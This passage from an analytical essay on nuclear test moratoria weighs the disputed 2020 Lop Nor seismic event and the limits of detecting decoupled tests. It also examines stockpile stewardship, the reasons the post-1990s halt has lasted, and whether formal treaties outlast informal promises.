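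NORSAR's figures imply a yield of 3 to 15 tons if China packed a device tightly in rock, or between 60 tons (3 × 20) and 600 tons (15 × 40) if it decoupled the explosion in hard rock. The tremor may also have been an earthquake.

### Weighing the evidence

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, makes the fullest public case for believing the United States. It attributes the second signal to an underground cavity collapsing after the explosion. This is doubtful because the CTBTO's published locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and the cavity should collapse at the site of the explosion. However, the locations are rough. With a station 720 kilometres away, an error of three degrees in direction moves the estimated location by almost 40 kilometres. For the same reason, Osugi's observation that both locations are more than 100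 kilometres from the test site is only weak evidence against a Chinese test.

SWP's reading has another problem. In a fully decoupled explosion, the cavity wall springs back undamaged, so a collapse within seconds would suggest that the cavity was too small to muffle the blast properly. SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much smaller. But that estimate assumes that China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what SWP needs to show.

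Satellite images do not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez, of a Washington think tank, compared pictures of Lop Nor's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnels without leaving visible traces. They also searched earthquake databases and found nothing at the test site, but these miss many small tremors. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's bulletin misses some events in the region below about magnitude 4.

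Small tremors are common around Lop Nor. Kitov used templates to search the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 over a wide area around the site and found 30 possible events. Twenty of them fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested that they came from mining and other industry. The 09:18 tremor also falls within those hours. A mine blast is still hard to reconcile with Yeaw's description of a single explosion, but outside experts have not confirmed that description.

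Nobody has announced finding radioactive gas from the event, and it is too late to look now because the forms of xenon that would reveal a test decay within days or weeks. The United States may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it does when Brumfiel asked. According to UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests. TWZ pointed out that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned any such testing in China. Better analysis of old data could explain the change. RCTWG (2026), a Californian tsunami group, guesses in a column that machine learning helped, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American analysts learned what to look for from explosions set off in Nevada between 2021 and 2023.

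The US accusation that China has tested is plausible but unproven. The seismic signal fits a small explosion slightly better than an earthquake, and China has reasons to test, but the public data would convince only people who already trust the US government.

### What small tests can teach

The value of a test grows with its yield, and so does the chance that somebody notices it. Liang summarises the National Research Council's findings on the smaller sizes:

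| Yield | What designers could learn | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few kilograms | Whether a warhead is safe in an accident; checks on computer models; whether some simple fission designs work | Almost certainly not |
| Up to 100 tons | More about safety; how to build low-yield fission weapons | Often, at a known site; probably not if decoupled |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs; whether a compact weapon works | Usually; uncertain if decoupled |
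| Several kilotons | Whether a new thermonuclear design works | Yes, and decoupling is not credible |

The third row is the worrying one because a decoupled explosion of a few hundred tons could help China make warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, or weapons for limited use in a war over Taiwan. New tests would also improve China's computer models, because it measured its past tests fairly crudely.

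Rodgers and Bermudez offer two more innocent explanations. Chinese scientists may have wanted to learn how to detect other countries' decoupled tests, or a safety experiment may have gone wrong. In December 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site. An accident could explain one explosion, but not the series that American officials allege.

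### Russia and the zero-yield line

The accusations against Russia are older and have less public evidence behind them. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, and the State Department has since accused it of supercritical tests, which break the zero-yield standard. The United States has not released a seismic signal like the one from Lop Nor, and very small experiments inside a sealed vessel would not produce one.

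Suspicion rests partly on history. The Soviet Union conducted 85 hydronuclear experiments at Semipalatinsk between 1958 and 1989, according to the catalogue that the National Research Council cites. Soviet physicists also used tiny chain reactions, releasing no more energy than a kilogram of TNT, to measure how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. Some of this work took place in 1960, so both superpowers were apparently conducting such experiments during the first moratorium. Russia still conducts perhaps six experiments a year at Novaya Zemlya. Its officials call them hydrodynamic, which would mean that they have no nuclear yield and are legal.

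Governments disagree less about the rule than this history might suggest. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) said that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding, and the State Department concluded in 2011 that Russia's statements supported it. Rodgers and Bermudez nevertheless call the lack of an agreed definition a significant part of the problem. An experiment just below the threshold looks the same from outside as one just above it, and only the people running it have the neutron readings.

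Tests this small have little military importance. The National Research Council thought hydronuclear tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its warheads, but were unlikely to help it develop new strategic weapons outside its past test experience. China had no known experience with hydronuclear tests, and its officials told two of the study's members that it does not conduct them.

### Inspections and closer stations

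If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China to explain the tremor and then requested an inspection. An inspection in July 2020, when radioactive gas and aftershocks might still have been detectable, would have had a better chance of finding evidence than one requested after an accusation almost six years later. The team would also have had to choose where to look, because the maximum search area of 1,000 square kilometres, drawn as a circle, is only about 36 kilometres across and could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations. The team would probably have gone to the test site instead, where there were tunnels and drilling to examine.

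The treaty also encourages countries to give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, and Osugi suggests that such notice might have prevented this dispute. The 300-ton threshold is relevant to a tremor equivalent to only 3 to 15 tons because a 300-ton mine blast, weakened 30 to 100 times by its spread-out charges, would look like a single explosion of 3 to 10 tons. Advance notice could remove some false alarms of this size, and governments could give it now.

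Seismic stations closer to the test sites would help more. Decoupling weakens slow vibrations much more than fast ones. The National Research Council estimates that for a one-kiloton explosion, the reduction falls from a factor of about 70 for slow vibrations to 10 at 25 vibrations per second. Fast vibrations fade with distance, so this difference helps only nearby instruments. Several stations around Lop Nor would also locate a tremor properly and record its waves from different sides. Yeaw says that China refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Closer stations are still plausible, since Moscow accepted American instruments near Semipalatinsk in 1986.

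The United States can also improve detection without anyone's permission. When the National Nuclear Security Administration imitated a decoupled test with chemical explosives in September 2026, it added tracer substances and measured ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas. The results should help because data on decoupling in hard rock is so scarce. But chemical explosives release their energy less densely than a nuclear device, and Nevada's geology differs from Lop Nor's. Other governments would also have to trust American analysts' conclusions unless Washington shared the data.

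### Opening the test sites

Detecting explosions of a few kilograms requires someone at the site with instruments. In 2005, the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed voluntary openness measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. SWP reports that Joe Biden's administration later invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but that China and Russia declined.

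Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five powers agree on a definition of a test and arrange reciprocal visits to Nevada, Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nor. If Trump insists on testing, they would accept a deal allowing monitored explosions below perhaps 500 tons. Such a deal would be better than unlimited testing, but it would legalise some of the most useful small tests and replace a simple rule with one that requires accurate yield measurements. A government could also claim that a 700-ton test was only 500 tons more easily than it could explain away a large explosion under a total ban.

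The talks between the United States and China are more promising, though at an early stage. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China first suggested the visits, in meetings with American officials in 2026. The two sides discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports that they have also talked about test sites, but only informally and mostly around meetings of the five powers. Sputnik reports that Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September.

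A laboratory tour would reveal little about what happens in the tunnels at Lop Nor. In March 2026 China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, but they learned nothing about testing from it. For a visit to help with verification, it would have to include radiation measurements of an actual experiment, as Jill Hruby suggested in 2023. Both governments would also need to repeat the visits often enough that neither could schedule prohibited work between them.

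## Why has the later moratorium lasted longer than the first?

Most governments that could test today would learn less from it than the superpowers did in 1961, and the United States would need years to prepare a useful test. These two changes explain much of why the later moratorium has lasted longer. China, India and Pakistan have also stopped, though they could still learn a good deal from testing. For them, the likely reaction abroad is probably a more important reason.

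The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear Testing* gives three reasons why countries still refrain from testing: the penalties North Korea suffered, the small benefit of further tests to countries that have already done many, and confidence in stockpile stewardship. Others point to monitoring, domestic obstacles, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the calm of the 1990s.

| Condition | 1958–61 | 1990–96, as the later halt began | 2022–26 |
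|---|---|---|---|
| Testing had become less useful | No | For the superpowers; France and China wanted more tests | For the United States, Britain and France; less so for China, India and Pakistan |
| Laboratories had a substitute for testing | No | Mostly plans | Yes |
| The country with the most tests gained from a freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors could detect most useful tests | Not underground | Mostly | Mostly |
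| A restart would be slow | No | Months in the United States | Two to three years in the United States, probably less in Russia and China |
| Testing carried a stigma | Yes, because of fallout | Yes | Yes, if outsiders notice |
| Non-nuclear states had bargained for a halt | No | Yes | Yes, but with less leverage |
| The great powers were on good terms | Only briefly | Mostly | No |

Two moratoria that differed in so many ways are too few to isolate one cause. But stigma and the leader's advantage existed both times, so neither alone can explain why the later one has lasted longer. The later moratorium has also continued after good relations ended.

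### Less to learn

During the first moratorium, weapon designs were still changing quickly, and both superpowers had improvements they wanted to test. By 1990, both had tested hundreds of designs. France and China fit this explanation best, since each insisted on a last set of tests and then stopped.

The stewardship programme did not cause the halt in testing, however. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, but Clinton did not set up the programme until 1993, and in 1999 the laboratory directors still could not promise that it would work. Its main contribution came later, when it satisfied the people best placed to demand more tests. In 1961 weapon designers and generals pressed both governments to resume testing, and Soviet military pressure also ended Gorbachev's moratorium, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). By contrast,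 Brandon Williams, now head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told senators in 2025 that he "would not advise testing" (Horschig, *Fragile Consensus?*, 2025).

India and Pakistan are the best evidence against this explanation. Horschig suggests that both might need tests to build hydrogen bombs, yet neither has tested since 1998. China is weaker evidence. It has tested far less than the United States or Russia and is expanding its arsenal fast, but a 1999 congressional report alleged that China had obtained American warhead designs, which would reduce its need to test.

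### How stockpile stewardship works

Stewardship breaks the question of whether a warhead would explode properly into smaller ones that scientists can answer without a nuclear explosion. Technicians take sample warheads apart to look for signs of ageing. Scientists measure how the materials behave under extreme conditions, feed the results into computer models and check the models against records of past tests. Gibson (2025), in *Answers from underground*, quotes Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, calling testing "the world's biggest shortcut". A successful explosion meant nobody had to understand every detail of the weapon.

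Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the general or admiral in charge of American nuclear forces assess every type of warhead. Their assessments go to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. If an urgent fault seemed to require a test, officials would not wait for the next annual report. Frank Rose, a former deputy head of the NNSA, told Axios that the government had been able to vouch for the arsenal every year since the late 1990s (*Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs*, 2025). The latest certification came a few weeks before Trump's announcement about testing, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026).

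The research behind these assessments would cost about $4.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 if Congress approved the request. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, gives the main parts:

| Programme | Request for 2027 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment science | $1.5 billion | Subcritical and other experiments |
| Inertial confinement fusion | $914 million | Recreating the heat and pressure inside an exploding weapon |
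| Advanced simulation and computing | $910 million | Computer models and the machines that run them |
| Rapid and advanced capabilities | $499 million | Designing new kinds of weapon quickly |
| Other research and engineering | About $0.7 billion | |

The fastest of the computers, El Capitan, can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. The fusion programme uses a giant laser at Livermore to crush tiny capsules of hydrogen fuel. In April 2025 the laser delivered 2.08 megajoules to a target that released 8.6, about four times as much:

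8.6 ÷ 2.08 ≈ 4.1

That is roughly the energy of two kilograms of TNT. The US government does not treat such shots as nuclear tests, because they involve no weapon and no fission chain reaction.

For a subcritical experiment, engineers lower a steel vessel containing plutonium and chemical explosives into tunnels nearly 1,000 feet beneath the Nevada desert. The explosives compress the plutonium while two X-ray machines, together called Cygnus, photograph it. Afterwards the crew permanently seals the vessel into the end of a tunnel. Gibson describes two more machines under construction. ZEUS will fire neutrons into the plutonium and measure the resulting gamma rays to show how close it came to a chain reaction. From the early 2030s, Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator, should be able to take four pictures of the last stage of compression.

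Progress is slow. One engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory began preparing in 2018 for a series of experiments due to start in early 2026. In 2023 officials hoped to reach three experiments a year by the end of the decade.

### What it cannot show

No subcritical experiment or laser shot shows a whole warhead working from the first detonation to the last stage of fusion. That evidence comes from tests done before testing stopped, so the models are most trustworthy for designs close to those already tested. Scientists at Los Alamos want Scorpius because they still have questions about how plutonium behaves late in an implosion.

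Critics of stewardship often exaggerate what a few explosions would add. If n tests all succeed, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the warhead's reliability is at least

r = 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 55 percent for five tests and 82 percent for 15, the most that the 1992 law allowed for all types of warhead together. A test can expose a serious design fault, but nobody ever carried out enough tests of one warhead to establish high reliability by counting successes. Engineers have always had to rely on inspections, tests of individual parts and their understanding of the physics.

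New designs are the more serious problem. Williams says the NNSA will no longer define itself solely as a stewardship organisation. One of its teams aims to demonstrate new weapons within two years and deliver usable ones within another two. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts worry such designs will lead to demands for tests. The worry seems fair, but the laboratories can reduce the risk by keeping the nuclear parts close to designs they have already tested.

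Stewardship also depends on continued spending. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that many of the facilities it requires are decades old. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) shows that the request for research funding is 38 percent above the previous year's regular funding, but a House committee has proposed 20 percent less for weapons overall than was requested.

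The laboratory directors also have a conflict of interest, because the programme they are judging pays for their laboratories. So it matters that the National Academies agree that the United States can maintain its warheads without tests. The programme has also helped the moratorium politically. In 1958 John McCone worried that good scientists would leave the laboratories if they had nothing to test, but stewardship gives them interesting work and expensive machines.

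### The leader's advantage

A country that is ahead in nuclear weapons has a reason to want a freeze on testing, as Eisenhower's science advisers argued in 1958. In November 2025, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, made much the same case against new American tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that the United States would lose diplomatic influence over countries with little test experience if it resumed testing.

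The argument that a freeze benefits the country that is ahead helped persuade Eisenhower to stop testing, but being behind gave Khrushchev a reason to start again. The United States had then carried out between two and three times as many tests as the Soviet Union, a far smaller lead than it now has over China. If being behind were enough to end a moratorium, China should have left the current one long ago. The leader's advantage helps explain why American governments have wanted a freeze, but the countries behind them need some other reason to accept it.

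### Better monitoring

Horschig writes that the International Monitoring System has discouraged countries from testing in secret by making it almost impossible. It is almost impossible for tests above about 500 tons, but not for much smaller ones. Monitoring had little to do with how the first moratorium ended, since the Soviet Union announced its tests, and the later moratorium began before the network existed.

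Better sensors have probably made the halt more durable, because a government that wants to develop a new thermonuclear warhead can no longer expect to hide the tests it would need. It would have to test openly and accept the political consequences, which for India could include losing its nuclear trade. Exposure was less of a deterrent to Khrushchev, who tested partly for the publicity.

### Law, money and delay

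In September 1961 the United States resumed testing ten days after Kennedy ordered it. An instrumented test would now take 24 to 36 months to prepare. According to the National Research Council study cited by the Congressional Research Service, environmental, health and safety rules cause more of the delay than technical work does. The president can declare a national emergency and waive those rules.

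The NNSA has not had a separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear tests in the 2027 budget request, although the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on readiness. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The delay gives Congress, allies and voters time to object, and may leave the decision to another president.

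Money matters less than it might seem. Horschig cites a 2003 estimate from Sandia National Laboratories that one underground test would cost at least $132 million, and suggests that a shared interest in saving money could support a joint promise not to test. But the research side of stewardship alone costs about 35 times as much:

$4,567 million ÷ $132 million ≈ 35

Even after inflation, that money might pay for about 20 tests a year, so the United States is spending more to avoid testing than a modest test programme would cost.

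Law and local protest mattered more at the start of the moratorium than they do now. Kazakh protesters helped to close Semipalatinsk, and Congress forced a reluctant President Bush to halt American tests. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, by the former energy secretary, says the American law prompted other countries to stop. The law did stop Britain, but the Soviet Union and France had already paused, and China went on testing for almost four years.

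These obstacles are also much weaker outside the United States. Russia still has its Arctic test site, far from most voters, and in 2024 the site's head said it could resume testing "at any moment" if ordered. China has never faced a protest movement like Kazakhstan's. American delays may still restrain both countries indirectly, because neither has had to decide how to respond to an American test.

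### How strong is the stigma?

Governments now expect to have to justify testing. Horschig counts six tests this century, all by North Korea, and at least 11 threats to test. Most of the threats are conditional, which suggests that the governments making them do not want to be blamed for testing first.

But disapproval was strong during the first moratorium too, and it was more personal because people feared fallout would harm them. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, campaigned for a test ban in 1956, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to defend itself against critics who said its tests were making people ill. Although stigma discourages testing, it also makes the threat of a test more useful. The shock value of testing attracted Khrushchev, who wanted to frighten Western publics over Berlin. Horschig sees something similar in Russia's recent nuclear threats, which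 have been most severe when its advance in Ukraine was slowing.

Foreign anger has a mixed record of changing behaviour. It did not keep France from testing in 1995, although Chirac ended the series two tests short of his maximum. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 despite the recent reaction to France, then both stopped. North Korea kept testing through 11 years of sanctions. NTI is probably right that North Korea's treatment warned others, but the five recognised nuclear powers had already gone ten years without testing when North Korea first tested.

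American opinion is also less settled than the word "taboo" implies. In 2019 CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that overwhelming majorities of both parties wanted to continue the moratorium. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing* (2025) surveyed 3,235 adults just after Trump's announcement. It found 46 percent against resuming tests, 34 percent in favour and 19 percent unsure. TASS's *Americans mostly disapprove of Trump's nuclear testing plan* gives the split by party:

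| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 22% |
| Independents | 25% | 42% |
| Democrats | 18% | 65% |

The two surveys used different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Still, many Republicans seem to have taken their view from Trump. A president could probably conduct a nuclear test without losing the support of most of his party, at least at first.

The stigma also depends on others noticing the tests. If the American accusations are true, China and Russia have kept to the norm in public while carrying out tests too small for outsiders to confirm.

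### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The first moratorium predated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1995, the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent, and the nuclear powers agreed to complete a test ban by 1996 and exercise "utmost restraint" in the meantime.

This bargain helped produce the test ban treaty, but it did not immediately stop anyone from testing. China tested within days of the conference, and France announced its last series the next month. The other members had given up their best source of leverage by making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. They did not withdraw from that treaty when the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 or when Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

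The bargain may matter more if testing resumes openly. A large American or Russian test would break a promise that most governments believe they made concessions to get, and some might reconsider their own commitments. Nobody knows how many would, which gives the nuclear powers another reason to be careful.

### After Crimea and Ukraine

The end of the Cold War made it much easier to stop testing. The Soviet Union was short of money and falling apart, and the United States no longer had a rival racing to build better warheads. But good relations were not necessary to keep the halt going. It continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has carried out an acknowledged test since that invasion, a period already longer than the first moratorium.

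Crises do not always lead to nuclear tests. The first moratorium survived the U-2 incident in 1960, and the Cuban missile crisis pushed both sides back towards a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, when the Berlin crisis coincided with its military's demand for better warheads. Russia has so far responded to the war in Ukraine by withdrawing its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and threatening to test, which has milder consequences for Russia than testing would and can be repeated. Rusten still thinks the risk of a return to testing is higher than it has been for decades. She may well be right, since good relations no longer help prevent it.

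### When restraint pays

A simple model from game theory helps show why some of these changes matter. Two countries repeatedly choose whether to test. In each round, a country gets T if it tests alone, R if both refrain and P if both test, where T > R > P. If one breaks the halt, the other takes k rounds to respond, and after that both test forever. Each country values the next round d times as much as the present one, where d is between 0 and 1.

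Refraining forever is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Breaking the halt brings T for k rounds and P ever after, which is worth

[T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP] / (1 − d)

Restraint therefore pays when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The table also shows the result if the gain from testing alone drops to 3.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the payoffs.

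| Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest d if T = 5 | Lowest d if T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Slow responses make cheating more attractive, so countries must care more about the future for the halt to hold. Lowering the value of testing has the opposite effect. With a three-round delay, reducing the payoff from cheating (T) from 5 to 3.5 lowers the required weight on the future (d) from 0.79 to 0.58. Mature designs and stewardship have had roughly this effect for the United States. Very small hidden tests would draw a slow response, but they also offer little gain. If T were only 3.1, a country would need a d of just 0.60 to refrain, even if nobody responded for six rounds.

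The model also suggests why the first moratorium was fragile. If a country expects its rival to resume soon anyway, it has less future restraint to lose. Suppose d is 0.9 but there is a 30 percent chance in each round that the rival will end the halt for good. The effective weight is then

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

which is below the 0.79 needed when T is 5 and the response takes three rounds. By mid-1961 the Americans were preparing to test and had spent 18 months saying that they were free to do so. Khrushchev could reasonably doubt that the halt would last much longer, whatever he did.

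The model leaves out a great deal. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and an American test could prompt several others to test, as the UN's disarmament chief implied when she warned of "reciprocal tests" in August 2026, according to Lederer. Permanent testing is also an unrealistic punishment. The superpowers agreed to a partial ban less than two years after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the five recognised powers responded to tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea with condemnation and sanctions. In the model, each country also knows what the other has done, which is not true of very small explosions.

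Finally, T may not be greater than R for every country. The United States already has the most test data and, given the diplomatic harm, might be worse off testing alone than if everyone refrained. If so, it would have no reason to break a halt it believed others were keeping.

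## Are formal treaties more durable than informal promises?

The longest-lasting commitment on nuclear testing is a treaty in force, the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has kept its three original members from testing in the air, under water or in space for 63 years. But the five recognised nuclear powers have gone more than 30 years without an acknowledged underground test, and no treaty in force requires that. A formal treaty is probably somewhat more durable than an informal promise, but by less than the 1963 treaty's record suggests, because governments tend to put into treaties what they are already willing to give up.

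### Why governments leave promises informal

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) calls "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" because no court can force a great power to keep its promises. He argues that treaties work because governments publicly stake their reputations on keeping them, which makes breaking them more politically damaging. Governments stake less on informal agreements, and choose them to avoid a visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms easy to change, or to save time.

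The 1958 moratorium fits this account. It took about ten weeks, from Eisenhower's offer on 22 August to the last Soviet test on 3 November, and needed no Senate vote. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years, by a count Lipson cites. But he also predicts that governments can abandon informal agreements more easily, partly because they skipped the ratification debates that would have built domestic support.

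Lipson lists what a government weighs when it considers breaking a promise. In symbols, it keeps the promise when

d × (F + c) ≥ G

where G is the immediate gain from breaking it, F is the future benefit it would lose, c is the damage to its reputation, and d is how much it values the future, from 0 to 1. Legal form mainly changes c. Suppose G is 8, F is 9, and c is 1 for an informal promise but 4 for a treaty. The informal promise then holds only if d is at least 0.8 (8 ÷ 10), while the treaty holds down to about 0.62 (8 ÷ 13). At 0.7 only the treaty survives, and at 0.5 neither does.

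Lipson expects governments to care less about the future in a crisis, so treaties are weakest when countries most need them. A signed test ban might therefore not have stopped Khrushchev from resuming tests in 1961, when he wanted to put immediate pressure on the West over Berlin.

### Hard law and ways out

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements by three qualities. Obligation means the rules legally bind states, precision means the rules clearly define what states must do, and delegation means third parties have authority to interpret the rules and settle disputes. The paper rates the Limited Test Ban Treaty as binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation. The 1958 moratorium would score low on all three, since the governments never agreed on a text or on what counted as a test.

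According to Ku and Diehl's *International Law* (2009), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that hard law, such as a treaty in force, makes commitments more credible. Soft law, such as a moratorium, is easier to agree on and intrudes less on sovereignty. If this is right, a treaty in force should outlast a moratorium, but governments will often have good reasons to settle for a moratorium.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studies how long agreements run and how states can leave them. In a 2001 article, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), she modelled two states that cannot predict how an agreement will divide the benefits. If they sign for a short period, they can see who gained more and then adjust the terms, which is more useful when the division is more uncertain. But if other events obscure the agreement's effects, the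 states learn little, and a permanent agreement spares them from renegotiating.

Eisenhower's offer to stop testing for one year at a time makes sense under this theory, because neither side knew who would lose more by stopping. The Clinton administration also wanted an easy way to leave the CTBT after ten years, when nobody knew whether stockpile stewardship would work, but it dropped the idea in January 1995. The model treats each country as a single actor, so it leaves out a danger of short agreements. In 1959, each deadline gave the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission another chance to argue for ending the halt.

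Exit clauses are common in treaties. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements and escape clauses in 19 percent, with some agreements containing both. Only 13 had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. She argues that such clauses help agreements last because states can respond to surprises without breaking the rules, while notice periods and similar conditions discourage them from leaving for a quick advantage.

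Members can withdraw from the Limited Test Ban Treaty with only three months' notice. That is short by ordinary standards, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts even four months at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements. No member has used this withdrawal clause. However, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar clause, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but this did not prevent the tests.

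### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Legal form | Monitoring | Exit rule | Length, to early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 moratorium | Separate declarations | Each side's own sensors | Expiry dates, then American notice of no fixed length; the Soviet promise was conditional | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed first |
| 1985 Soviet moratorium | One country's declaration | American sensors, including some in Kazakhstan from 1986 | Expiry dates, then a condition: no American test | Almost 19 months | The Soviet Union resumed after an American test |
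| 1990s halt | Separate declarations, later backed by signatures on the CTBT | National sensors and the International Monitoring System | No common rule; Russia's promise is conditional | 30 years 4 months since the last acknowledged test by any of the five | Still holds, apart from disputed very small tests |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Treaty in force | National sensors | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | 63 years | No member has acknowledged a test in the banned places |
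| CTBT | Signed but not in force | International Monitoring System, without on-site inspections | Six months' notice once in force; until then a signatory can announce that it will not join | 30 years 2 months since it opened for signature | No signatory has acknowledged a test |

The table supports Abbott and Snidal less than it first appears to. The 1963 treaty, which is in force, has lasted longest, and the two early moratoria failed quickly. But that treaty let its members test underground, so keeping it was much easier than giving up tests altogether. The 1990s halt and the CTBT also largely cover the same restraint, so they should not count as two successes.

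Atmospheric tests allow a fairer comparison. France has not conducted one since 1974, nor China since 1980, although neither has joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty. A treaty was evidently not necessary for lasting restraint, but the countries that signed one stopped 11 years before France and 17 before China. That gap is hard to attribute to the treaty, because the superpowers already knew how to test underground in 1963, while France and China had more to learn.

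### Do treaties cause restraint or record it?

High compliance can be misleading. In a 1996 article, also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that it often means states wrote a treaty requiring little more than they would have done anyway. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is an example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 and soon said they would respect its 150-kiloton limit, but it entered into force only on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

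The signatures on the CTBT raise the same problem. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and six of them signed: the five recognised powers and Israel. The other three, India, Pakistan and North Korea, carried out every test that any government has acknowledged since the treaty opened for signature. If signing had nothing to do with testing, the chance that the three testers would be exactly the three that never signed would be

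1 ÷ C(9, 3) = 1 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.2%

where C(9, 3) is the number of ways to choose three states from nine. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show that signing prevents tests. India, for example, stayed out partly to keep its freedom to test, so its decision about the treaty largely reflected what it already intended.

There are too few cases, and they differ too much, to isolate the effect of legal form. The three moratoria and the one comparable treaty in force date from different periods and ban different things. The current moratorium has also had other advantages, including warhead designs that needed less testing, and nobody knows how long it or the 1963 treaty will last. Ratified arms treaties can end too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START expired in February 2026.

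### When somebody breaks the rule

A commitment can survive a violation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, held that a state which breaks a rule but claims an exception to it confirms the rule rather than weakening it. In 1993 Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the related argument that a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, which can be well short of perfect. On this view, a violation that a government openly defends as its right does more damage than one it denies or excuses, especially if other governments follow its example.

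The Limited Test Ban Treaty has survived several apparent violations. In January 1965, a Soviet underground explosion threw up radioactive debris that reached Japan, and some American tests also sent debris across the US border. Neither government left the treaty. In September 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern ocean that many experts attribute to a secret Israeli test, which would have violated the treaty because Israel is a member. No government admitted responsibility, and no other member began testing in the atmosphere.

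The moratoria have a more mixed record. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it defended its tests as necessary, and the United States resumed its own within two weeks. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the recognised nuclear powers condemned them and did not resume testing themselves. China denies carrying out the test that the United States alleges took place in 2020, which suggests that it still accepts the norm against testing, or at least sees a disadvantage in rejecting it. Trump's proposal to test "on an equal basis" is more dangerous to that norm than the alleged test, because the United States would be responding to a secret violation by openly testing too.

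### Is the present moratorium really informal?

The present halt rests on both informal promises and law. Governments declared their moratoria separately, but all five recognised nuclear powers have also signed the CTBT, and Britain and France have ratified it. Signing legally obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. The halt also relies on the zero-yield standard from the treaty negotiations, a funded monitoring organisation and some limits in American law.

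In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the testing halt has weak legal obligation, fairly precise rules and limited delegation. The monitoring staff can collect and analyse data, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) discusses how hard and soft law can work as alternatives, complements or antagonists. Here they are mostly complements, because the declarations cover the years when the treaty is not in force and the treaty organisation makes those declarations easier to check.

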